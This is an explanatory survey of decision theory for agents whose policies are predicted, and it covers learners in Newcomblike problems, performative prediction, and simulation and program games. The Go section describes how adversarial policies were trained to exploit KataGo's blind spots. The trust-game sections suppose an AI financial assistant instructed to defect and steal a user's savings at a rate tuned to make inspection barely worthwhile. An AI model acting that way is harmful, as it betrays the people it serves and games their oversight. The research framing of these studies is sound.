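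FDT also faces a technical problem. A decision function is a mathematical object with fixed outputs, so an agent that considers a different output has to ask what would happen if something logically impossible were true. Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT's main drawback compared with CDT is the lack of a satisfactory account of how to do this. Schwarz points out that in mathematics anything follows from a false supposition, including both that the box is full and that it is empty.

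MacAskill adds that there may be no fact about whether two physical systems run the same function. A predictor might also go by nationality, if Scots tended to take one box and the English both. She wouldn't be running anything like the agent's algorithm, so a functional agent would presumably take both boxes, even though she still rewards taking one. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) still argues that the theory is too vague to give real recommendations and that its supposed recommendations are implausible.

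Demski answers that updateless theory avoids the technical problem in single-player games with known rules, where one can compute the expected utility of each policy. Newcomblike decision processes avoid it in the same way. Demski and Garrabrant see a different difficulty outside such models. The theory requires the agent's earlier self to have foreseen every situation, but a realistic agent will think of possibilities that its earlier self never considered.

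### Could the agent be the prediction?

A causal agent might follow the ex ante optimal policy if it doubted that the reading was over. Suppose Newcomb's predictor works by simulating the agent. An agent facing the boxes may then be the simulation, in which case taking one box causes the predictor to put in $1,000,000. If the agent thinks it has a 50% chance of being the simulation, and it cares about the real agent's winnings, taking one box is better by $499,500 on average. Seeing a full box needn't remove the doubt, because the predictor has to show the simulation a full box to learn how the agent responds to one.

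*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* examines how far this idea can go. A predictor who is right 75% of the time can be modelled as one who simulates the agent half the time and otherwise fills the box at random. More complicated readers may require several simulations. In one example, Dorothea plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against her twin Theodora, who makes her choice twice without remembering the first time. If Dorothea cooperates with probability *p*, Theodora cooperates each time with probability 1/6 + 2*p*² − 4*p*³/3. Theodora would behave the same way if she ran three simulations of Dorothea for each choice and followed the majority five times out of six. That would make six simulations and one real Dorothea, so Dorothea should think she has a one in seven chance of being real.

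The paper's answer is a qualified yes. If the reader's behaviour changes smoothly with the agent's probabilities, and if the reader's actions at different times are independent of one another once the policies are fixed, there is a way to assign such beliefs so that CDT permits every ex ante optimal policy, though it may permit other policies too. In some cases where the reader's behaviour changes abruptly, no reasonable way of assigning beliefs always works.

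The predictor doesn't have to run a literal simulation. The paper suggests that an agent might identify with anything that is certain to act as it does, including a prediction in someone else's mind. Schwarz would probably disagree. When a commenter argued that the person facing the blackmailer might be only a hypothetical version of the victim, he replied that he was sure he was the real one.

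## What do learning agents settle on in such environments?

Many reinforcement learning systems start without a model of their environment. They learn from experience how much reward each action tends to bring, and favour the actions that have done well. In a Newcomblike decision process (NDP), this can lead them to a policy that is best only as long as the environment's response stays the same.

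Bell and colleagues study value-based learners, which use a table of action values to choose what to do. Each entry, Q(s, a), estimates the total discounted reward that follows from taking action a in state s. An ε-greedy learner takes the action with the highest value, except that with a small probability ε it tries a different one. A softmax learner takes each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/T), where T is the temperature. At a high temperature it chooses almost evenly, and as the temperature falls it chooses the action with the highest value more often.

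With only one state, when the learner takes action a and receives reward r, it replaces Q(a) with (1 − α)Q(a) + αr, where α is the learning rate. With more states, a common method called Q-learning adds to r the discounted value of the best action in the next state.

Each reward reflects the environment's response to the learner's policy at the time. The learner's table of action values doesn't record how that response would differ under another policy. If the policy changes slowly, the difference between two action values therefore measures only the effect of taking one action rather than the other, not the effect of the environment reading the policy.

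In a version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds 5 and the opaque box holds 10 if the predictor fills it. A learner that starts by taking one box half the time ends up always taking both. At first the predictor fills the opaque box half the time, so one-boxing averages 5 and two-boxing averages 10, and the learner shifts towards two-boxing. By the time it takes one box in 10% of rounds, the averages have fallen to 1 and 6, but two-boxing is still ahead by 5. The learner's average reward falls from 7.5 to 5 along the way, although each change favoured the action with the higher value.

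### Ratifiable policies

A policy is strongly ratifiable if every action it takes has the highest value given that the policy is in place. This is the usual meaning of "ratifiable". A policy is weakly ratifiable if the actions it takes are all equally good, even if an action it never takes would be better. Any policy that always takes the same action, such as one-boxing, is therefore weakly ratifiable.

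Bell and colleagues prove that a value-based learner can converge only to a strongly ratifiable policy, on two conditions. The learner must eventually take only actions whose values are at or very near the highest, and its values must become accurate if its policy converges. If the final policy favoured a worse action over a better one, the learner would eventually discover the difference through exploration and switch. Q-learning and two related methods meet the second condition in continuous NDPs if they store their values in a table, try every action infinitely often and have suitable learning rates.

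A learner that stops exploring may settle on a policy that is only weakly ratifiable. It could take one box forever because it has too little experience of two-boxing.

Bell and colleagues also prove that every continuous NDP has a strongly ratifiable policy. In Newcomb's problem the only such policy is to take both boxes, which is the worst policy available. In Death in Damascus the only one is to choose each city with equal probability, which is the best.

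There can also be several ratifiable policies. Suppose a learner and another player earn 2 each if both choose *a*, 1 each if both choose *b*, and nothing otherwise, and the other player draws its action from the learner's policy. Always choosing *a*, always choosing *b*, and choosing *a* a third of the time are all ratifiable. A learner could settle on always choosing *b* and earn half of what it would earn by always choosing *a*.

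### Learners that never settle

A learner may be unable to reach a ratifiable policy even when one exists. In Death in Damascus, an ε-greedy learner that keeps exploring can't converge, because it never chooses evenly between the cities. A softmax learner can converge, because its choice probabilities change gradually with its action values.

Bell and colleagues tested this on an asymmetric version, in which fleeing to Aleppo gives a reward of 5 instead of 0 if Death is there. If the agent flees with probability q, the average reward is 10 − 5q for fleeing and 10q for staying. These are equal at q = 2/3, which is both the only ratifiable policy and the best one, with an average reward of about 6.7.

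The temperature after n rounds was n^(−α), where α is now the cooling rate. Bell and colleagues counted a run as successful if the learner valued Aleppo at 5.5 or more after 5,000 rounds (always fleeing earns 5). They made 20,000 runs at each cooling rate, with rates spaced 0.025 apart, and 510,000 at each of the more closely spaced rates between 0.5 and 0.55. The learner reliably found the two-thirds policy if the temperature fell slowly enough. In their experiments, the success rate consistently had a kink at α = 0.5.

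Slow cooling doesn't always make a learner converge. In the Repellor Problem, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each of the three actions with equal probability. But near that policy, an action the learner takes slightly more often than the others earns a larger bonus, so the learner takes it even more often. Bell and colleagues prove that a slow-cooling softmax learner almost surely never converges on this problem.

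They conjecture the same for a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10, and the opponent plays each move with the same probability as the learner. If the learner mostly plays rock, so does its opponent, and paper becomes the best move. Once it mostly plays paper, scissors becomes the best move, and then rock again. They also believe that for an ε-greedy learner even the long-run share of each move never settles. They have proved neither claim, but in five runs with ε = 0.01, the learner kept rotating among the moves, and each phase lasted longer than the one before.

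The ε-greedy learner is better off in this game if it doesn't settle, because the only ratifiable policy, playing each move a third of the time, is also the worst policy. It loses 3 a round on average. A learner that always plays rock draws every round, and the rotating learner loses only about 0.09 a round during each long phase. In Death in Damascus, by contrast, a learner that keeps switching cities almost always picks the one where Death is waiting.

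Newcomb's problem has a similar exception. Suppose an ε-greedy learner values one-boxing at about 10. When it tries two-boxing it usually gets 15, because the predictor expected one-boxing. After a few such trials it switches to two-boxing. The predictor then leaves the opaque box empty, and a few rewards of 5 push the value of two-boxing back below 10. The learner has rarely taken one box since the switch, so it still values one-boxing at about 10 and switches back. If exploration is rare, this learner takes one box nearly all the time and earns about 10, though its policy never converges. If it had started by valuing one-boxing below 5, it would have stayed with two-boxing.

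This is consistent with another theorem by Bell and colleagues, about learners that become deterministic in problems with one state. If such a learner takes several actions a positive share of the time in the long run, always taking any one of them must be as good as always taking any other. Always one-boxing earns 10 and always two-boxing earns 5, so the learner can take only one of them a positive share of the time in the long run, but it could be either.

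### Models that change their own data

Researchers who study prediction have drawn the same distinction between policies. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) covers models whose predictions affect what they predict. If a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default, it charges more interest, which makes default more likely. Organisations usually deal with such changes by retraining the model on newer data.

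A model is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data it produces, so retraining on that data returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model would do better when each is scored on the data it produces itself.

| For policies in NDPs | For deployed models | Best when the response |
|---|---|---|
| ratifiable | performatively stable | stays fixed |
| ex ante optimal | performatively optimal | changes with the choice |

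In one of their examples, a model predicts a coin toss from a feature X, which is either 1 or −1. The model gives heads a probability of ½ + θX. For one choice of constants, the true probability is ½ + 0.2X + 0.2θX, so a more confident model makes the coin more biased. Repeated retraining moves θ from 0 to 0.2, then 0.24, then 0.248, and it converges to 0.25. At that value, the model gives heads a 75% probability when X is 1, which matches the true probability.

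The optimal value is θ = 1/3. That model predicts 83% when the true probability is 77%. Its exaggeration makes the coin easier to predict, and its average squared error is 0.183, compared with 0.188 for the stable model.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the loss function, which measures the model's errors, is smooth and sufficiently curved, and the data respond weakly enough to the model. Stable and optimal models are then close together. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge. For example, if the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least ½ and 1 whenever it predicts less, the retrained model alternates between predicting 0 and 1.

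Abrupt responses like this do occur. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites evidence from Wisconsin's public schools, where students whose predicted chance of graduating is just below a cutoff are much more likely to graduate than those just above it. Schools often give extra help to students below such a cutoff.

Farina and Perdomo show that a learner can always reach approximate stability, however people respond to its predictions, if it may randomise among models. It can run any no-regret algorithm, meaning one whose average regret goes to zero, and then pick at random among the models the algorithm has produced. Regret is how much better the best single model would have done if the environment's responses had been the same.

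But low regret doesn't imply high reward. In Newcomb's problem, an agent's regret grows by 5 every time it takes one box, because two-boxing would have earned 5 more from the same boxes. A no-regret learner must therefore take both boxes in nearly every round, and earns about 5 a round. The ε-greedy learner that kept returning to one-boxing has a regret of about 5 a round but earns twice as much.

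Mandal and colleagues extended performative stability to reinforcement learning, where the policy also affects which states come next. They proved that retraining converges to a stable policy if the learner's objective includes a large enough penalty for concentrating on a few states and actions.

An environment with several states allows two definitions of stability. Mandal calls a policy globally stable if no other policy would earn more in the environment that it produces. Local stability compares actions only in the states that the policy visits, assuming the agent follows that policy afterwards, so for a single policy this is the same as being ratifiable in those states. Mandal gives an algorithm whose mixture of policies approaches local stability in any environment, even one that responds abruptly. Global stability is harder to achieve, and in one of his examples every mixture falls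 short of it by at least a fixed amount.

### Gradients that include the response

Policy-gradient methods change the action probabilities directly, in whichever direction raises the expected reward. Whether this works in an NDP depends on whether the gradient includes the environment's response to the policy. In Newcomb's problem, a policy that one-boxes with probability p has value 5 + 5p, so the full gradient is +5 and favours one-boxing. If the method treats the contents of the boxes as fixed, the gradient is −5 and the policy moves towards two-boxing.

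Basu and colleagues compared their method, which uses the full gradient, with two retraining methods that aim for stability. They ran each method 20 times for 1,000 iterations in a small grid world. Their method reached an average return of about 18, or 11 with a bonus for randomising. One retraining method stopped changing almost at once and stayed near 0, and the other made no notable progress.

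The theory behind the method is weaker than these results. For one class of environments, Basu and colleagues prove that the method gets within about R/(1 − γ) of the best possible return, where R is the largest reward and γ is the discount factor. No policy can earn more than R/(1 − γ) in total, so even a policy that earns nothing would meet this guarantee. They also point out that the grid world is the only benchmark available.

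*Simulating Eutopia* (2026) applies the method to simulated lending and compares it with an ordinary learner that has the same network and settings but treats the population as fixed. The method works backwards through a simulated copy of the population, so each loan decision gets credit for its effect on later applicants. A real bank would have to estimate how the population responds to its decisions.

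The paired comparisons that Chen and Huang use don't need that estimate. In Newcomb's problem, policies with p = 0.55 and p = 0.45 earn 7.75 and 7.25, which gives the correct gradient of 5. The drawback is that, under their bound, making the result ten times more precise takes at least 10,000 times as many policy evaluations. That may be feasible in a simulator but would be hard with real drivers, who need time to learn how each new policy behaves.

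### Scoring whole policies

A learner can also avoid two-boxing by scoring each policy instead of each action. It follows one policy until the reader has responded, records the average reward, and then tries another. Always one-boxing scores 10 and always two-boxing scores 5. Each score already includes the effect of being read, so the learner doesn't have to measure it separately. A car manufacturer could do the same by running its careful style in one city and its aggressive style in another for a year, instead of switching styles every day.

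Bell and colleagues report that earlier work usually finds that such learners converge to the best of the policies they consider. Bell and colleagues also mention neural networks that predict a policy's reward from its description, so the learner would not have to try each policy. They leave open how practical this is.

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) proposes a learner that tests hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. The learner must keep testing any hypothesis that keeps promising more than the learner expects, and may reject it only if the rewards in those tests fall far enough short of the promises. The learner's own estimates must also not be too high on average.

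They apply this to a problem in which one option always pays ½. The other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option, and 0 otherwise. If the agent expects to choose the first option, the second looks better, but choosing it always pays 0. One hypothesis recommends the first option and promises ½, which that option always pays. The learner therefore can't keep expecting less than ½. It can't keep overestimating its reward either, so it must earn at least ½ on average, which requires choosing the first option nearly every time. The contradiction doesn't arise because the learner never estimates what the other option would have paid.

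Aryal and colleagues' agent also scores whole policies. It is based on infra-Bayesianism, a theory for agents whose models of the world may all be wrong. A Bayesian agent gives each possible environment a probability and maximises its average reward. An infra-Bayesian agent can leave some of these probabilities unspecified, and it picks the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward.

In simulations of Newcomb's problem, averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent chose the best policy at every level of predictor accuracy. However, it knew the rules in advance, so it had nothing to learn and no uncertainty about the environment for the worst-case rule to act on. Its success therefore comes from comparing policies, and a Bayesian agent that compared the same policies with the same information would choose the same one.

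Aryal and colleagues tested learning on a different problem, in which the agent chooses between two arms. One gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7, and the other with probability 0.3. In risky environments, the better arm also has some chance of giving a penalty of 1,000. The baselines were Bayesian agents that either always chose the arm with the higher expected reward or explored by Thompson sampling, in which the agent samples an environment from its beliefs and acts as if it were the real one.

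When 99% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent had a median regret of 9.6, measured against an agent that knows which world it is in. The Bayesian agent that always chose the better-looking arm did equally well if it started with the right probability of a risky world, but its median regret was 610 if it started by believing that only 1% of worlds were risky. When only 1% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's regret was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for the Bayesian agent with accurate beliefs.

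Neither arm responds to the agent's policy, so these results concern caution about unknown dangers. The current version also handles only problems with a single state, a finite number of outcomes and few hypotheses.

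## What happens when one player can read another?

In the problems so far, the environment mostly responded to the agent's policy by a fixed rule. A reader with its own goals chooses its response. It is most dangerous to the agent when their goals are directly opposed, as in a zero-sum game, where whatever one player wins, the other loses.

Kovařík and colleagues give a simple case. Bob picks a whole number from 1 to *N*, and Alice guesses it. He pays her $1 if she is right, and she pays him $1 if she is wrong. If *N* is 10 and Bob picks every number with equal probability, Alice is right 10% of the time whatever she guesses, so Bob wins 80 cents a round on average. This is his maximin value, the highest average payoff he can guarantee against any opponent.

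Bob can tell Alice his probabilities and still win 80 cents a round. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that a player in any two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions can guarantee his equilibrium payoff even if his opponent knows his mixed strategy.

If Alice can foresee the number itself, Bob loses $1 every round, whatever probabilities he chooses. Foresight is worth up to $1.80 a round to her, because it turns an average loss of 80 cents into a gain of $1. Kovařík and colleagues prove that in a zero-sum game, the option to buy such foresight never leaves the buyer worse off or the other player better off in equilibrium.

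### Finding the weaknesses of a Go program

Bob is safe only because he knows the right probabilities. In a large game nobody can compute the maximin policy, and a learned policy may have weaknesses that a reader can find. In the board game Go, for example, players see each other's moves, so a perfect player wouldn't need to randomise and could publish its entire policy without losing anything. But no program is known to play perfectly.

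In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, which had learned by playing against itself. They could run its neural network on any position but couldn't see the weights. They trained an opponent against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with early versions and moving to stronger ones as the opponent began to win. When the opponent searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

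The first opponent Wang and colleagues trained beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo didn't search ahead. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the opponent was ahead on points. The researchers blocked this strategy and trained another opponent, which learned to lure KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then capture the whole ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning is above 99% for most of the game, and often collapses only one move before the capture.

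This opponent won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo used 4,096 steps of search per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any human. When KataGo used ten million steps, the opponent still won 72% of 50 games. Training the opponent took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo. The opponent still loses to human amateurs, so it isn't good at Go in general.

The attackers needed access to KataGo's network to find the weakness, but a player can exploit it without that access. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, learned the attack from records of the games. He then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without a computer's help. The program trained to beat KataGo also won a few games against two other programs whose networks it had never queried.

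From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. This stopped the original opponent, but after further training, the opponent won 47% of games against the improved KataGo.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences against newly trained opponents. All the defended programs in these results used 65,536 steps of search per move:

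| Defence | Games lost to a new opponent |
|---|---|
| Continued training on ring positions | 56% |
| Nine rounds of alternating attack and defence | 42% |
| A different type of neural network | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. One opponent trained against the nine-round program won 81% of games when that program used 512 steps of search, but only 4% when it used 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found it easy to defend against any fixed attack. But the attacker trains after the defender has stopped training, so it can look for whatever weakness is left.

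KataGo may still have many undiscovered flaws. KataGo's developer explained in a comment on *Beyond the Board: Exploring AI Robustness Through Go* that rings of stones can differ in size, surroundings and many other ways, and that they rarely arise when KataGo plays itself. What KataGo learns from ordinary positions doesn't carry over to them well enough. Each new opponent probably finds one or two of the resulting flaws and then stops searching.

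The weakness may still exist. According to *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the Go champion Ke Jie said in a livestream that people can beat the best programs by playing in a chaotic, seemingly hopeless style, even after giving the program a nine-stone head start. His claim is anecdotal, and the article reports no test of it.

### When it helps to be read

When the players' interests partly agree, a player can gain from being read. In a Stackelberg game, the player being read is the leader, who commits to a strategy, and the player reading is the follower, who sees that strategy and then chooses a best response.

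Kovařík and colleagues use the following game, in which Alice picks a row, Bob picks a column, and Alice's payoff comes first.

| | Bob plays left | Bob plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice plays up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Alice plays down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

If neither player can read the other, Bob plays left, because it earns him 1 more whatever Alice does. Alice therefore plays down, and she gets 2 while he gets 1. If Alice sees Bob's move before she chooses, her best response to right is up, which gives her 1 and him 2. Bob therefore plays right, and he gains 1 by being read because his move now affects hers.

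Bob can do better still if Alice sees only his probabilities. If he plays right with probability *q*, Alice earns an average of *q* from up and 2(1 − *q*) from down, so she is willing to play up as long as *q* is at least 2/3. At exactly 2/3 she is indifferent, and if she plays up, Bob averages 2⅓ and Alice only 2/3.

A leader who can commit to probabilities never has to do worse than in an ordinary Nash equilibrium, again assuming that the follower breaks ties in his favour. He can commit to his equilibrium strategy, and the follower's equilibrium strategy is still a best response to it. This guarantee does not hold when the follower also foresees the random result, as the guessing game shows.

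### Paying to read an AI

A Stackelberg follower sees the leader's strategy without giving up any payoff. In a simulation game, the reader chooses whether to give up some payoff to simulate the other player, who doesn't know whether she has. If she does, she learns exactly what he will do, including the result of any randomisation, and then plays her best response.

The main example is the saver, Alice, who can pay to simulate an AI financial assistant before she trusts it with her $100,000. If she trusts it and it cooperates, it makes a profit of $50,000, which she splits evenly with Bobble, the company that makes it. But Bobble may have instructed the AI to take all $150,000 instead. In thousands of dollars, with Alice's payoff first, the game without simulation is:

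| | AI cooperates | AI defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice trusts it** | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| **Alice walks out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If Alice trusts the AI, Bobble does better by having it defect. She therefore walks out, and both get nothing.

Suppose Alice has to pay 7 to simulate Bobble, the AI. Bobble still won't always cooperate in equilibrium. If it did, Alice would trust it without paying to simulate it, and then Bobble would do better to defect. So in an equilibrium where they do business, both have to randomise, and a player randomises between two options only if they are equally good for that player.

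This condition on Alice determines how often Bobble defects. Let *d* be the probability of defection. A simulation tells Alice to trust the AI if it will cooperate and to walk out if it won't, so her options are worth:

- trusting blindly: 25(1 − *d*) − 100*d*
- simulating: 25(1 − *d*) − 7

These are equal when 100*d* = 7, so Bobble defects with probability 7/100. A simulation then saves Alice 7 on average, which is what it costs her, and either option is worth 25 × 0.93 − 7 = 16.25.

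Alice's probability of simulating, *s*, has to make Bobble indifferent too. Cooperating always earns Bobble 25. Defecting earns it 150 if she trusts blindly and nothing if she simulates, or 150(1 − *s*) on average. These payoffs are equal when 1 − *s* is 1/6, so Alice simulates with probability 5/6 and trusts blindly otherwise.

Compared with walking out, Alice gains $16,250 on average and Bobble gains $25,000, which is as much as Bobble would gain if cooperation were guaranteed. Alice falls $8,750 short of $25,000 because, on average, she spends about $5,830 on simulations, loses about $1,170 to theft, and misses $1,750 in profit from the times when Bobble is set to defect.

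However, the option to simulate doesn't guarantee this outcome. If Bobble defects at least 72% of the time, simulating costs Alice at least as much as it can earn her, so she walks out without simulating. Bobble then gets nothing whatever it does and has no reason to change, so the bad equilibrium still exists alongside the good one.

### Why cheaper simulation need not mean more simulation

In the equilibrium where they do business, Alice simulates with probability 5/6 whether the price of a simulation is 7 or 1, because that probability comes from Bobble's payoffs, which don't include the price. However, Bobble defects with probability *c*/100 at a price *c*, so lowering the price from 7 to 1 reduces defection from 7% to 1%.

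Alice's gain, in thousands of dollars, is 25 − 1.25*c*, so each $1,000 off the price is worth $1,250 to her, because she saves on simulations and also deals with a more honest AI. This equilibrium exists for any price up to $20,000, where her gain reaches zero. Bobble earns $25,000 at every price below that, so the company has no incentive to make its AI even easier to inspect.

Kovařík and colleagues prove a general version of this. In every simulation game, the pattern of equilibrium can change abruptly at only a finite number of prices. Between two consecutive prices of this kind, an equilibrium can adjust to a new price while the simulator's strategy stays the same and the simulated player's probabilities change linearly. If someone paid Alice to simulate, she would do it every time, and Bobble would become a Stackelberg leader who can commit only to a single action.

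They also prove that cheap simulation can help both players whenever trust is the only obstacle to cooperation. By this they mean that letting the simulated player commit to an action would make both players strictly better off than in any Nash equilibrium of the original game. If simulation costs little enough, there is then an equilibrium in which the simulator sometimes simulates and both players do strictly better than before. (The proof assumes that whenever two responses are equally good for the simulator, they are equally good for the other player too.)

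In that equilibrium, the simulated player usually takes the action he would have committed to, and he deviates less often as the price falls. The theorem guarantees only that such an equilibrium exists, so the players could still end up in the equilibrium where Alice walks out.

The theorem also relies on an accurate simulation of the right program. Kovařík and colleagues point out that the other party might supply fake source code or change the code after sharing it.

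### When simulation does harm

Without the condition about trust, simulation can help one player at the other's expense. In zero-sum games such as the guessing game, it can only help the simulator. In the game where Bob gained by committing to play right, it can hurt the simulator, even though she is free not to use it.

Suppose Alice can simulate Bob to learn his move in that game, giving up 0.2 of her payoff each time. In one equilibrium, she simulates half the time and plays up otherwise, while Bob plays right 90% of the time. Alice averages 0.9 and Bob averages 2. If simulation were impossible, she would get 2 and he would get 1. To get 2 when simulation is possible, she has to convince Bob that she won't simulate him. If she only decides not to, he will still expect her to and keep playing right.

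The original equilibrium, in which Bob plays left and Alice plays down, also remains at this price. If someone paid Alice to simulate, that equilibrium would disappear, and she would end up with 1 plus the subsidy.

Simulation can also hurt both players. In another example, Alice invites Bob to join her in a startup that would earn each of them 100. If he agrees, he will keep his share in an account protected by a four-letter password. There are 456,976 such passwords, and a wrong guess would send Alice to jail, a loss of 999. Without simulation, she therefore doesn't try to guess, and they do business.

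Now suppose Alice can simulate Bob's choice of password. With the right password she can steal his share, which leaves her with 200 and him with −10. Simulating him is worthwhile if it costs her less than 100. Bob expects the theft and refuses to join, so each of them loses the 100 they would have earned. Bob needed to keep his password secret even though he had nothing dishonest to hide.

In some games, both players prefer simulation to have a moderate cost. Kovařík and colleagues describe a joint venture that would be unfair to the simulator if she never simulated the other player, and unfair to the other player if she always did. Either player can refuse to take part, so they cooperate only if simulation is neither free nor too expensive to use.

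There is probably no fast method for deciding whether simulation will help in an arbitrary game. Kovařík and colleagues prove that it is co-NP-hard to decide whether simulation adds an equilibrium at least as good for both players as every existing one. But if the payoffs contain no ties or special coincidences and simulating lowers the simulator's payoff only slightly, finding every equilibrium takes time proportional to the number of cells in the payoff table.

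### When the AI can randomise unpredictably

If an AI has a source of randomness that nobody else can predict, Alice can learn how likely it is to defect but not whether it will. Kovařík and colleagues (2024) find that this can undo the benefits of simulation in the trust game.

The payoffs above illustrate their argument. Suppose Bobble plans to supply an AI that always cooperates. It could instead supply one that cooperates 99% of the time, and Alice would still trust it after simulating it. Bobble can keep lowering that rate until Alice gains nothing on average from trusting the AI, which happens at 80%, since 25 × 0.8 − 100 × 0.2 = 0.

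By the time Alice sees this number, she has already paid for the simulation, so the price doesn't affect whether she trusts the AI. But she foresees that trusting it will earn her nothing, so she won't pay for a simulation. The only equilibrium outcome is again that she walks out.

The same paper proves that simulation can't produce an equilibrium that is better for both players in any game where the simulated player sees the simulator's action before he moves, provided he never picks a response that leaves room to make both of them better off. He can treat her badly after any action except the one he wants her to take, so he can leave her with no more from that action than she could have guaranteed herself anyway. The trust game is such a game, because Bobble's choice matters only once Alice has trusted the AI.

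Simulation becomes useful again if Alice can choose how much to trust the AI without the AI being able to tell. Kovařík and colleagues give an example with slightly different payoffs. Alice now picks the column, and her payoff still comes first:

| | Alice trusts it fully | Alice trusts it partly | Alice walks out |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI cooperates** | 20, 20 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
| **AI defects** | −100, 100 | −25, 25 | 0, 0 |

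Alice now prefers full trust to partial trust only if the AI cooperates at least 75/85 (about 88.2%) of the time. If Bobble supplies a less reliable AI and Alice simulates it, she will switch to partial trust, which is much less profitable for Bobble. Bobble therefore has a reason to lower the AI's reliability no further than 88.2%, where full trust earns Alice about 5.9 on average, leaving her something to spend on a simulation.

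In equilibrium, Bobble usually supplies this AI but sometimes supplies one that always defects. Alice either simulates first or gives partial trust without checking. If simulation costs 2, Bobble supplies the AI that always defects 8% of the time (since 25 × 0.08 = 2), and Alice simulates about 31% of the time. Alice gains about 3.4 on average, and Bobble gains about 17.2. The general theorem requires that Bobble profit enough from full trust and cooperation. Otherwise, Bobble might prefer to supply a less reliable AI and settle for partial trust.

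Simulation can also help when the players have to coordinate as well as trust each other. Suppose two joint projects each require trust, and Alice and Bob prefer different ones. Without simulation, the only equilibrium in the paper's model is for both to stay out. With simulation, there can be an equilibrium in which Bob usually sends a robot to work on Alice's favourite project but sometimes sends one to work on his own, and Alice sometimes simulates to find out which. Both do better than by staying out if the project they don't prefer is still good enough and losing Alice's trust would hurt Bob enough.

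The startup with the password also becomes possible again. If Bob's robot generates the password at random, Alice learns from a simulation only that every password is equally likely. Kovařík and colleagues use this to construct a game in which both players can gain if Alice can read only the probabilities of Bob's actions, but not if she can foresee the exact actions.

Alice's problem in the plain trust game is that she can't refuse a deal that is still slightly worth taking. Suppose she could commit to simulating Bobble and walking out unless it cooperates at least 95% of the time. With the original payoffs and a simulation price of 7, Bobble would meet this standard and earn 31.25 on average, and Alice would keep 11.75. Both papers rule this out by assuming that a simulator always takes her best response to what she finds. Alice's commitment would be credible only if Bobble could read her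 policy too.

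## What can players achieve when their programs read each other?

Alice could have held Bobble to a higher standard if each had been able to read the other. A program game gives both players this kind of access. Each player submits a program that takes the other player's code as input and picks an action in a base game, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. The players then get the base game's payoffs for those actions. In a program equilibrium, neither player can gain by switching programs while the other keeps theirs.

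A program may do anything with its input. It can ignore the other program and always defect, or cooperate only if the fifth character of the other program's code is an "a". The main restriction is that every program has to finish and produce an answer.

Preston McAfee described games between programs that read each other in 1984, J. V. Howard in 1988 and Ariel Rubinstein in 1998. According to *Program equilibrium* (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2013), Howard wrote a BASIC program that printed "Same Program" when given a copy of itself. Tennenholtz (2004) introduced the term "program equilibrium" in *Program Equilibrium*. He took from John von Neumann the idea that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. In his example, two programmers each decide whether to open their disk space to the public.

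Few markets today have programs that can read each other's code. In an interview with Filan (2026), *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld explained that trading programs play something close to a zero-sum game, so their owners keep the code secret. Bidders in an auction don't publish their algorithms either, even if the auctioneer publishes the one that picks the winner.

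### Cooperating with copies

McAfee, Howard, Rubinstein and Tennenholtz all found the same program for the Prisoner's Dilemma. It cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise defects.

With the payoffs used so far, if Alice and Bob both submit the copy-matching program, each program finds that the texts match and cooperates, so both players get 2. If Alice switches to any other program, Bob's program finds a difference and defects. Alice then gets 0 if her new program defects and −1 if it cooperates, so she is better off keeping the original. The same is true for Bob, so the pair is a program equilibrium.

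Alice would still like to defect while Bob cooperates, and get 3. But she can't make her program defect without changing its text, and Bob's program reads that text and responds to it.

The program needs its own text to make the comparison. The rules of the game can supply it, or the programmer can write the program as a quine, a program that reproduces its own code.

Mutual defection is still an equilibrium. If Bob submits a program that always defects, Alice can't get more than 0 with any program. Duclaux and colleagues prove that whenever the base game has an equilibrium in which nobody randomises, programs that simply play those actions are also in equilibrium. So the players still have to end up with the right pair of programs.

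### The folk theorems

Tennenholtz's main result covers other games and more players. It uses each player's threat point, the lowest payoff the other players can hold her to if she responds as well as she can. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Alice's threat point is 0, because Bob can defect and her best response then earns 0. A set of payoffs is individually rational if every player gets at least their threat point, and feasible if some combination of strategies produces it.

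Tennenholtz proves that the payoffs players can get in program equilibria are exactly the feasible and individually rational ones. Game theorists call this a folk theorem, after similar results about repeated games.

In the proof that programs can sustain a given outcome, all the players submit the same program. It lists each player's part in the agreed outcome and, for every player, the strategies the others can use to hold that player to the threat point. When it runs, the program compares the other players' programs with its own text. If they all match, it plays its player's part in the agreed outcome. If one differs, it plays its player's part in punishing whoever submitted that program. A player who deviates alone therefore gets at most the threat point, and the agreed outcome gives every player at least that much.

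The theorem also rules out equilibrium payoffs below the threat point. With two players, the threat point equals the maximin value, so each player can guarantee it with a program that ignores its input and plays the maximin strategy.

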